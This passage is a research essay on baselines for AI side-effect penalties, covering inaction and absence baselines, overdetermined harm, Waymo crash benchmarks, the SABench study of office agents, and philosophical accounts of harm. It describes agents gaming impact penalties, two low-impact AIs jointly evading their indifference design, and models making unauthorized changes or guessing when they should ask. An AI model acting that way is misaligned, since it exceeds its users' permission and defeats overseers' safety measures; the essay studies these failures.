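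For designers who cannot write such a reward, she proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, by running no-ops forward from the state at that moment. After the rescue, the new baseline contains an intact vase, so the agent is penalized for putting the vase back but not for standing still. On the way to the store, the baseline still has the door closed, so the agent has a reason to close it. Krakovna adds rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Without them, an agent that reached the store before the wind reached the vase would never be penalized for leaving the door open.

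This version avoids two of the objections. The penalty stops when the task is done, so the reward does not have to outweigh a continuing penalty, and the agent gains no new reason to resist shutdown. The version fails for tasks that give reward at every step, because the baseline then restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again. Krakovna therefore limits the proposal to sparse rewards, with no small rewards for partial progress.

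She also suggests computing a single penalty at the start, by simulating the agent's whole policy and the inaction policy and comparing where they lead. This was meant to get around the initial inaction baseline's dependence on how many steps have passed, since standard learning methods work more easily when the penalty depends only on the current state. Computing the penalty this way requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts require only predictions of what no-ops do.

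Judging whole plans helps at the red light, where a plan to stop leaves the pedestrian alive and incurs no penalty. The three objections all concern the reward, so none of them applies to the single penalty. But judging whole plans doesn't prevent bad offsetting. A plan to rescue the vase, collect 50 points and put it back ends up close to the baseline, so it scores better than a plan to leave the vase safe. To prevent that, the designer has to reward the finished state again, and then all three objections apply again.

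Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem and call for a new baseline. They sketch one for tasks with a goal state, using a causal graph, which is a diagram showing which variables affect which. The agent may undo anything except the consequences of reaching the goal. Arbital's nanomachines are a problem for this rule too. Their spread is a consequence of the painted cars, which are the goal, so the rule would forbid the agent to stop it.

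*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) offers a compromise that limits offsetting by time. The agent chooses a policy for a fixed window and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that window. It can close a door it opened a minute ago, but it has no incentive to reverse what it did last year. Naiff and Goel worry about reversing old changes because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. The window has to be long enough, though, because the penalty doesn't count any harm that occurs after the window ends.

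Returning to the initial inaction baseline also doesn't fix one fault of the stepwise baseline. Armstrong argues in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* that under either baseline, an agent penalized for changes in attainable utility may give up some reward to restrict its own later movements. In his example, a robot has to walk to a blue button, which takes it closer to a red button that serves as its auxiliary goal. The robot can avoid the penalty by first blocking itself from turning towards the red button, which it never meant to press. The follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes this to the deviation measure, which considers the best the agent could do for other goals, and not to resetting the baseline at each step.

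Recent designs still use the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopts it because a comparison with initial inaction can keep penalizing or rewarding an agent for a single past action. That repeated penalty also gives the driver a reason to brake.

### Cancelling a harm or making up for it

An agent that closes the door before the vase breaks prevents the harm, whereas one that replaces a broken vase only compensates the owner. Philosophers have debated when a later good deed does more than compensate, mostly in connection with carbon emissions. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that emitting and then offsetting is never equivalent to not emitting, and that even if the net results were the same, they would not be all that matters morally.

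Barry and Cullity (2021) think that pairing a risky action with one that reduces risk makes the whole permissible only in some cases. Their test uses four baselines, which *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (Berkey 2024) explains with boating examples. In one, a man's motorboat releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. On the same trip he runs a machine that extracts 100 units. The people downstream would have faced the same risk if he had done neither, so he has imposed no risk on them.

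Now suppose those people had already hired him to extract 100 units. He owes them the extraction whether or not he goes boating, so the right baseline is the river after he does the extraction but doesn't go boating. Against that baseline, the boat trip adds one expected death. The same reasoning applies to the cancer-curing system. Its operators asked for the cure, so the lives it saves don't offset the deaths it causes afterwards.

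In a third case, the man pays his neighbor Ned to cancel an equally polluting trip and then goes boating himself. The river is no more toxic than if he had done neither, but Barry and Cullity still judge this wrong. They compare the outcome with one in which neither man goes boating. Their fourth baseline combines the other three, so a set of actions must avoid excessive risk relative to each of them.

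Berkey accepts the verdict on Ned when no extractor exists, because then nobody may go boating and the man would be using Ned's intended wrong as his excuse. But suppose hiring an extractor and paying off Ned each cost $100. The man could then boat permissibly by hiring the extractor, whatever Ned intended, and Berkey thinks the people downstream have much less to complain about if he pays Ned instead. That seems right, at least if both options leave everyone facing the same risk.

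It also matters who receives the benefit. Barry and Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* describes a boater, Meg, who removes her toxin from the river she pollutes, and Greg, who pollutes one river and cleans another. Greg's harms and benefits balance in total, but he has made one population less safe and another safer, and it is unclear how he could justify that to the first. A side-effect penalty based on total deaths, like the one in the hospital example, treats Meg and Greg alike. To tell them apart, a designer would have to compare each group with its own baseline.

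Barry and Cullity were answering Orri Stefansson, who thinks carbon offsetting resembles Greg's case because the people it helps are probably not the people the emissions harm. They imagine a lottery in which someone draws a numbered ball from a bag to decide who will suffer a harm. Shaking the bag first will probably change who suffers, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to suffer. In their view, removing enough greenhouse gas at the right time is like shaking the bag. They acknowledge that this reply depends on not knowing who will be affected. An agent that could predict which people its emissions would harm, and which other people its offsets would help, would be in Greg's position.

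In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) grants that offsets probably move harm from some people to others, but argues that this need not be unjust.

Delay is a further difficulty, because the gas is in the air before the offset takes effect. Barry and Cullity estimate the resulting harm using the philosopher John Broome's figure that one person's lifetime emissions cause a total loss of about six months of life. That figure assumes that emissions stay in the atmosphere for over 1,000 years. If the offsets lag by a year on average, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or roughly four hours. They think ordinary convenience can justify a harm that small, since a lifetime of driving carries a larger expected harm. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024), a reply to Elson, gives delay more weight and argues that, even apart from delay, there is a defensible default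 that could justify not emitting at all.

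## Comparing with a world without the agent

An absence baseline removes the agent from the comparison world. In the invented hospital, this gives 35 deaths, compared with 70 under the inaction baseline. Anyone using an absence baseline has to decide how the agent comes to be missing, how people respond to its absence, and how much else is missing with it.

### A switch that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI system to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without otherwise changing the world much. In their proposal, the signal that starts the system travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't. The system's impact is the difference between the world given *X*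 and the world given ¬*X*. One of their formulas for it is

$$R = \max_{v} \big|P(v \mid X) - P(v \mid \neg X)\big|$$

where *v* is a description of the world in terms of a great many coarse measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. If some description has a probability of 0.30 when the system starts and 0.10 when it doesn't, *R* is at least 0.20. The system estimates *R* itself and loses reward in proportion to it.

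The formula works only if the system might fail to switch on. The probability of *v* given ¬*X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of ¬*X*. If the system were certain to start, the divisor would be zero and there would be no baseline. But the designers can make the chance of failure as small as they like, as long as it isn't zero, so a system that almost certainly starts can still be compared with a world without it.

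Conditioning on ¬*X* treats the failure as evidence about everything else, which can distort the penalty. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one summer in ten is hot, and that the wire fails once in 1,000 attempts in a cool summer but once in 100 in a hot one. The chance that the summer is hot is then about 53% if the wire failed and about 10% if it worked. The penalty would therefore include a difference in the weather that the system didn't cause. The system could even reduce the penalty by causing some of the things that hot summers bring, such as power cuts.

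A causal supposition avoids this. It sets the switch to "off" in a causal model and leaves the weather unchanged, so the chance of a hot summer is 10% in both worlds. The hospital's figure of 35 came from the same kind of calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this option in a footnote but use conditioning for simplicity. The two methods agree if the failures come from random motion in the gas unconnected with anything else, so a designer who conditions has to choose the source of noise carefully.

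### What people do when the system is missing

Neither method removes people's reactions, because those are effects of the failure. Armstrong and Levinstein expect people to doubt their probability estimates and probably try again. If the second attempt works a minute later, the "world without the system" contains the system from then on. Almost anything the system then does, however drastic, would happen in both worlds and so wouldn't count as its impact.

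*Humans get different counterfactuals* suggests a possible fix. The start signal first passes through a stage that works 99% of the time, and then through the stage that almost never fails. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal. If the second stage fails once in a million attempts, people who blame the first stage will be right about 9,999 times in 10,000. A 1% chance of failure doesn't make them doubt their models, and it is high enough for them to plan for, for instance by committing not to try again immediately. The system measures its impact against the world in which the second stage fails, where people act as they planned to if the first stage failed. The weak point is the commitment, because a company that has just paid for a large training run would have a strong reason to break it.

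A system's mere presence also has effects. News that the AI had done anything might spread and influence economic policy or later AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that no penalty weight would then be both safe and useful, because the system would either do nothing or have a large impact. They suggest a sealed box that hides whether the system is running, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence.

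In the hospital, such a box would turn the absence baseline into an inaction baseline. Staff who didn't know the system had failed to start would keep treating unflagged scans as clear, and 70 patients would die instead of 35. The harm from relying on the system would be the same in both worlds and would cancel out. This is reasonable in a penalty, since the system has no control over whether it is installed, but it hides the harm a hospital needs to know about before buying the system.

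A long silence would reveal the failure, so Armstrong and Levinstein also consider putting a substitute in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector. The comparison is then with a world that contains the substitute, and the system's safest option is to imitate it. To get useful work anyway, they compare only worlds in which the work succeeded. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the system fails to start. The baseline is the one case in a thousand in which the random pick outperforms all the others. The system can then recommend the best stock without penalty, as long as the rest of the world looks as it would after a lucky guess.

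### How much to remove

Suppose an AI coding assistant gives a programmer some insecure code. "Without the AI" could mean any of five things:

| Missing from the comparison world | What would probably happen instead | Who might need the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation | The programmer asks again and gets similar code | The programmer |
| One running copy | The provider passes the request to another copy | An engineer running the servers |
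| Every copy of the model | The programmer uses an older or competing model | The developer, before a release |
| The developer | Competitors take over its customers and staff | An investor |
| The technology | The programmer writes the code or copies it from a forum | A government |

The insecure code might appear in the first four comparison worlds but not the fifth, or in all five if the forum's code has the same flaw. The comparison also depends on the date of the removal, because a developer that closes today leaves behind published research and competitors it inspired, which wouldn't be there if it had never existed.

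A baseline that removes only one conversation can make a large total effect look negligible. If the assistant wastes one second for each of a million users, the loss in each conversation is tiny, but the total is about eleven and a half days. Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) discusses drivers in a city like Los Angeles who fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. None makes the air perceptibly worse for anyone. Parfit suggests imagining that each driver's total effect fell on one person, and he thinks the driver's actual conduct is just as bad as that would be.

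These small effects are real, whereas an agent makes no difference if something else would have done the same in its place. Parfit illustrates this with a cart that carries water to wounded men in the desert. A pint poured into the cart gives each man an extra drop if the cart is half full, but makes a pint overflow if it is already full.

### Three suppliers and one fraud

Now suppose that three firms sell voice-cloning tools and a gang of fraudsters subscribes to all of them. Any one tool would be enough for the whole fraud, which costs its victims $9 million. Let *A*, *B* and *C* each be 1 if that firm sells its tool and 0 if it doesn't. The damage in millions of dollars is

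$$D = 9 \cdot \max(A, B, C)$$

The damage is still $9 million if any one or two of the firms are missing, and falls to zero only if all three are. Each firm's impact is therefore zero compared with a world without that firm, and the three impacts add up to zero, although the firms together make a difference of $9 million.

The sum can also be too high. If the fraud needs both a voice-cloning tool from one firm and a service that fakes phone numbers from another, removing either prevents all of the damage. Each firm then has an impact of $9 million, and the two impacts add up to twice what the victims lost.

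The same problem affects penalties for AI agents. Armstrong and Levinstein note that many low-impact systems could have a large impact together, and suggest making each one indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. But they also show how this indifference could let two systems have a large impact together. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each counts as having a low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid.

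Armstrong and Levinstein intend this to get useful work out of low-impact systems, but it would also allow some harms. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) describe two people who each inject a victim with a substance that is harmless alone but deadly when mixed with the other. If two AIs gave these injections, each assuming the other was off, neither would find that its injection had any impact.

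If each AI instead assumes that the other is on, it will detect the deadly mixture but miss damage like that done by the three suppliers, which any one of them could cause alone. To detect both kinds of harm, a designer has to test removing groups of agents as well as individual ones, and the number of groups doubles with every agent added.

### "Someone else would have done it"

One of the three firms could defend its sale like this:

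1. If the firm had refused to sell, the fraudsters would have used another firm's tool.
2. The victims would then have lost just as much.
3. A sale harms people only if they would have been better off without it.
4. If a sale harms nobody, the seller is not responsible for the victims' losses.

So the firm is not responsible for the losses. The same reasoning applies to the other two firms, so nobody is responsible for a $9 million fraud that could not have happened without at least one of them.

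The first two premises are factual claims, and people often accept them too easily. A competitor's tool might cost more, arrive later or have better safeguards. Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urges AI researchers to quit. A researcher could reply that their company would hire someone else, but the replacement might be less skilled, which would slow the company down, or less worried about safety, which would be a reason to stay.

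The premises are more plausible when competition drives the harm. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that the problem is not specific to one company. If that is right, removing one developer would leave most of the pressure in place, and comparing the world with and without each developer would attribute little of the problem to any of them.

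Derek Parfit's best-known reply targets the third premise. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes him worse off, but Parfit held that the two people together harm him and that each acts wrongly by taking part. Petersson (2004) reports in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the group that does the harm is the smallest one such that, if none of its members had acted, the victim would not have been harmed. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders, so the group includes all three software firms but not the shop that sold the fraudsters their chairs.

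Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, thinks this reply confuses "not all of them acted" with "none of them acted". He imagines a journal that rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. Each would have recommended rejection whatever the other did. So if they had not *both* recommended it, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Likewise, if the three firms had not all sold their tools, at least one still would have, and the fraud would have gone ahead, so the group makes no more difference than its members do.

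Petersson seems right about what would have happened. But a government that can ban all three sales has no reason to care which firm would have sold if the others hadn't. It should compare against the world the ban would bring about, in which none of them sells.

Carlson and colleagues object instead that it is too easy to belong to the group. Suppose the fraudsters use only the first firm's tool, while the other two firms offer theirs as ready replacements (a case of pre-emption). The three offers still form the smallest group, although two of the tools played no part in the fraud.

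Parfit withdrew the reply in his 1988 draft. He held there that the two shooters together act wrongly but that neither does individually, if we judge by what someone who knew all the facts ought to do. But people have to act on the evidence they have, and on that basis each shooter may well be acting wrongly. Each person ought to refuse if they lose nothing by refusing and there is the slightest chance that enough others will refuse too.

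Refusing to sell usually costs the firm some profit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both of its competitors refuse. The firm's refusal then prevents an expected loss of $90,000, so a profit of $20,000 doesn't justify the sale. If the competitors are certain to sell, refusing prevents nothing, and Parfit looks instead at the agents' motives and earlier actions. Two shooters who agreed in advance that both would shoot acted wrongly when they agreed, because each made the other more likely to go through with it. Firms that agree to keep selling as long as the others do are in the same position, since they help to make the first premise true.

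The fourth premise is the weakest. Petersson accepts that an act harms someone only if it makes a difference, but he thinks an act that makes no difference can still be wrong, and the agent can share responsibility, because the act helped to cause the outcome. On this view, the firm is right that refusing would not have reduced the victims' losses, but it still bears some responsibility for them.

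### Whose choice the comparison serves

An absence baseline works best for someone who can decide whether the agent will be there, such as the hospital manager who has not yet bought a system. That manager should also ask what the hospital would use instead. The figure of 35 deaths applies if the hospital would otherwise have no such system. If it would otherwise buy a competing product that led to the same 40 deaths, buying this one makes no difference.

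Judging an agent's conduct by the same comparison excuses too much. Suppose a chemical plant has a careless backup controller that would dump toxic waste into a river. An AI system running the plant could dump the same waste without penalty, because the river would be just as polluted without the AI. Rules based only on a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, have a similar weakness. The three software firms could each truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and a regulator who approved them one at a time would allow the whole $9 million fraud.

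## Comparing with a default policy

Doing nothing is dangerous for a system that steers a car, because without commands the car keeps going in the direction it was pointing and soon leaves the road. The designer of a side-effect penalty for such a system therefore has to use a default policy other than inaction as the baseline.

### Spilled coffee on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a crash in the baseline hides smaller damage. On a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent with a stepwise baseline isn't penalized for spilling it.

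Inaction rollouts barely help. Suppose the agent takes a bend too sharply and spills the coffee, but a no-op at that step would have sent the car off the road two steps later. Let the coffee be worth 1 while it is in the cup and 0 afterwards, with a discount of 0.99. In the baseline, the coffee stays in the cup for two steps, which gives a rollout value of about 0.02. The actual value is 0, so the penalty is about 0.02 before weighting, whereas the same spill in a parked car would incur a penalty of 1. The designer could make the weight fifty times larger, but the agent would then be penalized fifty times too heavily for damage that the crash would not have caused, such as flattening a bicycle at the roadside.

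The initial inaction baseline, which assumes the agent does nothing from the start, works if the car is parked at that point. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, in which case this baseline also includes a crash. They say an expert could instead write a policy known to be safe, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard the general problem as open.

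Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but admit that it is hard to define independently of the task. A lane-keeping default suits a commute, but parking or making way for an ambulance would count as a deviation from it. Braking to a stop, another possible default, is safe in a parking lot but dangerous on a highway. The designer has to know where the car is and what it is for to choose between these defaults, but side-effect penalties were supposed to work without that knowledge.

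Turner suggested a simpler approach in the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post (written as Vika). A designer could train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of the no-op at every step. A crude lane-keeper that doesn't spill the coffee would restore the full penalty of 1, provided the rollouts use it too. But the policy's mistakes would also become part of the baseline. If the lane-keeper can't recognize pedestrians, an agent that hits one may receive no penalty.

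### Four places to find a default

| Source of the default | Who fixes it | What counts as impact | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | Whoever measures what people usually do | A departure from the usual result | Most drivers speed past a school, so an AI car that speeds too has no impact |
| A competent substitute | Whoever chooses the substitute | Doing better or worse than the substitute would have done | An AI car detects a pedestrian in thick fog and hits him anyway, but no human driver would have seen him |
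| A duty or professional standard | Lawmakers, courts, a profession or a developer | Falling short of the standard or exceeding it | A guideline recommends a drug that turns out to be dangerous, and an AI system prescribes it |
| What the user authorized or expected | The user, or whoever interprets the request | Any change outside the permission | A user asks for a fraudulent email and the agent sends it |

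Ordinary practice is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be bad. When an insurance-industry study found that driverless taxis crash less often than people, Streetsblog USA (2026) ran a headline calling the human safety bar "way too low". The standard can be set higher than ordinary practice, but then someone has to decide how much higher, as courts do in negligence cases.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has a standard of this kind. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Engineers fitted the model's response times to human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict arose. They can shift those times to match a faster or slower percentile of drivers, and they base the shift on the minimum level of risk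 they consider acceptable. Another company could use the same model with slower responses and pass a car that Waymo would fail.

### Waymo's cars and the human driver

Waymo measures its effect on road safety against a less demanding substitute, the average human driver covering the same distance. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, that means about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

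The benchmark starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two human drivers, while a collision involving a Waymo car usually involves only one Waymo car. Across the US in 2022 there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so confusing the two rates would make human drivers look almost twice as safe. Waymo then raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

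The correction for unreported crashes affects the size of the reduction but doesn't change the conclusion. If Waymo makes the correction by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%.

The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used hourly traffic data to make that adjustment for an earlier set of 127 million miles. They estimated that people who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was again 82% lower than the adjusted benchmark.

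*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

All these comparisons use average drivers, some of whom are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo hasn't published a crash-rate benchmark for sober drivers, because it lacks good data on how many miles impaired people drive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that impaired drivers cover 2% of the miles and account for 20% of the injury crashes. The rate for everyone else is then

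$$3.77 \times \frac{0.80}{0.98} \approx 3.08$$

and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 78%. To erase it, impaired drivers would have to account for about 83% of injury crashes. The adjustment would probably be larger at night. A road-safety official quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) said that impaired driving is most prevalent late at night and at weekends, and Waymo does a disproportionate share of its driving late at night.

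The evidence on newer cars is better. An insurance study that Waymo cites found that the company's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the more demanding baseline made little difference.

Removing the trip makes a much larger difference. If every rider would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a train, none of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, and its roughly 180 injury crashes were all additional. In reality some miles replace human driving and some don't. Let *q* be the share that do, and assume that those drivers would have crashed at the benchmark rate. The net change in injury crashes is about

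$$180 - 1020\,q$$

which is negative once *q* exceeds about 18%. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. But the threshold applies to its own miles. If more than about 82% of those are new, crashes go up, even if the fleet adds only a tiny amount to the city's traffic.

Empty trips complicate the comparison further, because a person driving their own car wouldn't have made the trips between riders. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from driverless operators, most of them from Waymo, and found that about 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. If 40 of every 100 Waymo miles were empty (an invented figure), Waymo's injury crash rate over only the miles with a rider would be about 1.1, and the reduction would be 70%.

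An empty car also has nobody inside to injure. Jang compared how often people were hurt in the more severe driverless and human crashes, and attributed about 42% of the difference to empty cars. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% too. That is a good reason to think the cars crash less per mile, but it doesn't show how many of those miles were necessary.

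### SABench and the user's permission

There are good crash statistics for human drivers, but no equivalent record of how a careful person would have handled someone else's email. For an AI assistant with access to an inbox, the obvious default is to make only the changes the user authorized.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its developers ran 11 language models once on each task, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every task comes with a list of permitted changes, and a program treats everything outside the list as collateral damage:

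$$CD = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here *W* is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the set the user authorized, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ is the set of allowed bookkeeping changes. The only allowed bookkeeping change is marking an email as read when the agent also replies to it, forwards it or handles it in a similar way. Reading never counts against the agent, because it changes nothing.

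In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about an API timeout, and the ticket system has an open ticket about the same complaint. The agent is allowed to reply to the client, but four of the 11 models also commented on the ticket. This counts as collateral damage, even though some employers would welcome the comment.

In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit that description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the list of permitted changes is empty and any change is a violation.

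The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure is inflated because ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. These tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs behind that figure. Most of the problem was that models guessed when they should have asked. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

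The figures also depend on how strictly requests are interpreted. If any extra change to an object the user authorized the agent to edit is acceptable, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3%. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, it falls to 7.6%. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 of the changes without seeing its labels. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority matched the benchmark's label on 72 of those. In the other six, the majority considered a flagged change authorized. The remaining 28 changes had no clear majority, so a default based on what users expect would often be hard to determine.

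A strict default also makes agents hesitate. When the developers told three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named, collateral damage fell by 52% to 71%, but the models completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of collateral damage, at 5.5%, and asked the most unnecessary questions. An agent that only asked questions would cause no collateral damage, much as a heavily penalized agent does best by doing nothing.

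SABench measures whether agents stay within their permission, and explicitly distinguishes this from measuring harm. It counts both a stray comment on an internal ticket and a confidential email to the wrong customer as violations, although a separate label records whether outsiders can see each one.

### What happens or what should happen

A default policy can be based on what people actually do, like Waymo's average driver, or on what an agent is allowed to do, like SABench's lists. Researchers disagree about which kind to use in a side-effect penalty. Philosophers face the same choice when they define harm or distinguish threats from offers.

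Krakovna defended a descriptive baseline in her exchange with adamShimi, who objected that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. She replied that the word "killing" partly caused this intuition, because it implies responsibility. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

The best argument for a descriptive baseline is that it removes an incentive to interfere. Suppose the baseline is instead a world in which nobody ever crashes at a certain junction, because nobody should. An AI car would then be penalized for every crash that other drivers have there, and could reduce its penalty by blocking the junction, much as the agent in the sushi world pushed the dish off the belt. A descriptive baseline also lets people who disagree about what is good agree on how much the agent changed.

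Those who want a normative default, such as Lindner and colleagues, can cite the winding road example. "What happens by default" has no neutral meaning there, because an engineer decides whether a missing command makes the car hold its course, brake or hand control back to a person. Any sensible engineer would choose the safest option, which is already a judgment about what should happen. An engineer who refused to make that judgment might end up with a crash as the baseline, and the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee.

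The interference argument is convincing against a baseline that describes how the *world* should be, but it fails against one that specifies how the *agent* should act. If the default is a careful driver in the agent's place, other people still crash at the junction in the comparison world, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it. The coffee also stays in the cup in that world. A normative policy therefore seems the better choice for training a system that steers a car.

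A city that wants to know how driverless taxis have changed its roads still needs a description of how people actually drive. Waymo uses both defaults. It compares itself with average drivers to measure its effect on the status quo, and with the attentive-driver model to assess whether new software is safe enough to release.

Krakovna's objection that normative defaults require human input still stands. SABench's developers had to write a separate set of permissions for each of their 47 task templates. They say coding agents would need new rules about which files an agent may edit.

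## Defining harm: default action or default outcome

An AI agent can exceed its permissions without harming anyone, as with the stray comment on a support ticket. It can also harm someone while doing exactly what the user asked, for example by sending an email that causes somebody to lose their job. To decide whether an act harmed a person, most philosophers compare how well off the person is with how well off they would otherwise have been. In 2022, two groups of computer scientists used this idea to define harm mathematically. One group compares the act with a default action, while the other asks whether the act caused an outcome below a default level of well-being.

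### Better off without it

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues call this the predominant definition and cite the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg among its sources. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), also calls counterfactual accounts dominant, despite many objections based on special cases.

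The philosopher Ben Bradley gives one such case, which Hanna (2015) discusses at length in *Harm*. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't changed his mind, so on this account the change of mind harms Robin. Bradley objects that Batman merely fails to benefit Robin.

Hanna accepts the verdict, though he thinks the harm is small. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by persuading Batman not to give the gift, and that this persuasion works only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must be harmful too. Hanna adds that the account doesn't make every missed benefit a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin his car and decides against it, the decision may not harm Robin, because without it Batman might have forgotten the idea and Robin would be no better off.

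Justin Klocksiem, who wrote *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), later tried to separate suffering a harm from doing one. On his view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't do the harm, because he is neither causally nor morally responsible for it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reply in *Doing Harm* (2023) that performing a harmful act is doing harm, just as performing a kick is kicking. They also think Klocksiem needs "negative events", such as Robin's not being very happy, to explain what the harm consists in. If those count as events, a man who receives $50 suffers a harm by not receiving $1,000.

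Pre-emption causes the opposite problem. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on this account it didn't harm him.

Hanna replies that the heart attack is harmful in one respect but not overall. This has some appeal, because a man who is about to die either way has little reason to care which cause kills him. But to explain why the heart attack is harmful in even one respect, Hanna groups it with the cannonball and says that together they deprive Batman of his future. Carlson and colleagues doubt that grouping events can solve the pre-emption problem.

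Alastair Norcross describes a harder case. Knight, who has been to anger management classes, chokes Phil in anger. If he hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. The account implies that the choking benefits Phil. As Bradley points out, an attacker could then make his assaults beneficial just by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do something worse.

To avoid this, Hanna changes the comparison for free actions. He compares the choking with a world in which Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil. Knight also meant to restrain himself, and Phil would have been worse off if Knight hadn't, so Hanna has to pick out Knight's more fundamental intention, which was to hurt Phil. This gives the right answer about Knight but is harder to apply to an AI system whose intentions nobody can identify.

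Allowing any available alternative as the comparison would be simpler, but it would count too many actions as harm. If the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both, the rule correctly says he did harm, because he could have left Batman alone. But it also says that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because he could have given them to him.

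### Causing a bad state

Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin define harm without comparing how well off the person is with how well off they would otherwise have been. On Harman's account, you harm someone if you cause them pain, disease, disability, death or a similar condition. Knight therefore harmed Phil by causing him pain, whatever Knight would otherwise have done. In one of Shiffrin's cases, Veronica accidentally breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Shiffrin judges that the rescue harmed Betty, even though she would have drowned without it.

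It is hard to say what makes a state bad. Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that being dead is widely held not to be bad in itself. If harming means causing a state that is bad in itself, then a painless killing is normally harmless. Harman includes death on her list of bad states, but anyone explaining why it belongs there will probably mention the life the victim has lost, which brings back the comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

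Defining a bad state as having less than before also fails, for the same reason as the starting-state baseline. Johansson and Risberg imagine a boy who is recovering from a long illness until his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, yet she has plainly harmed him.

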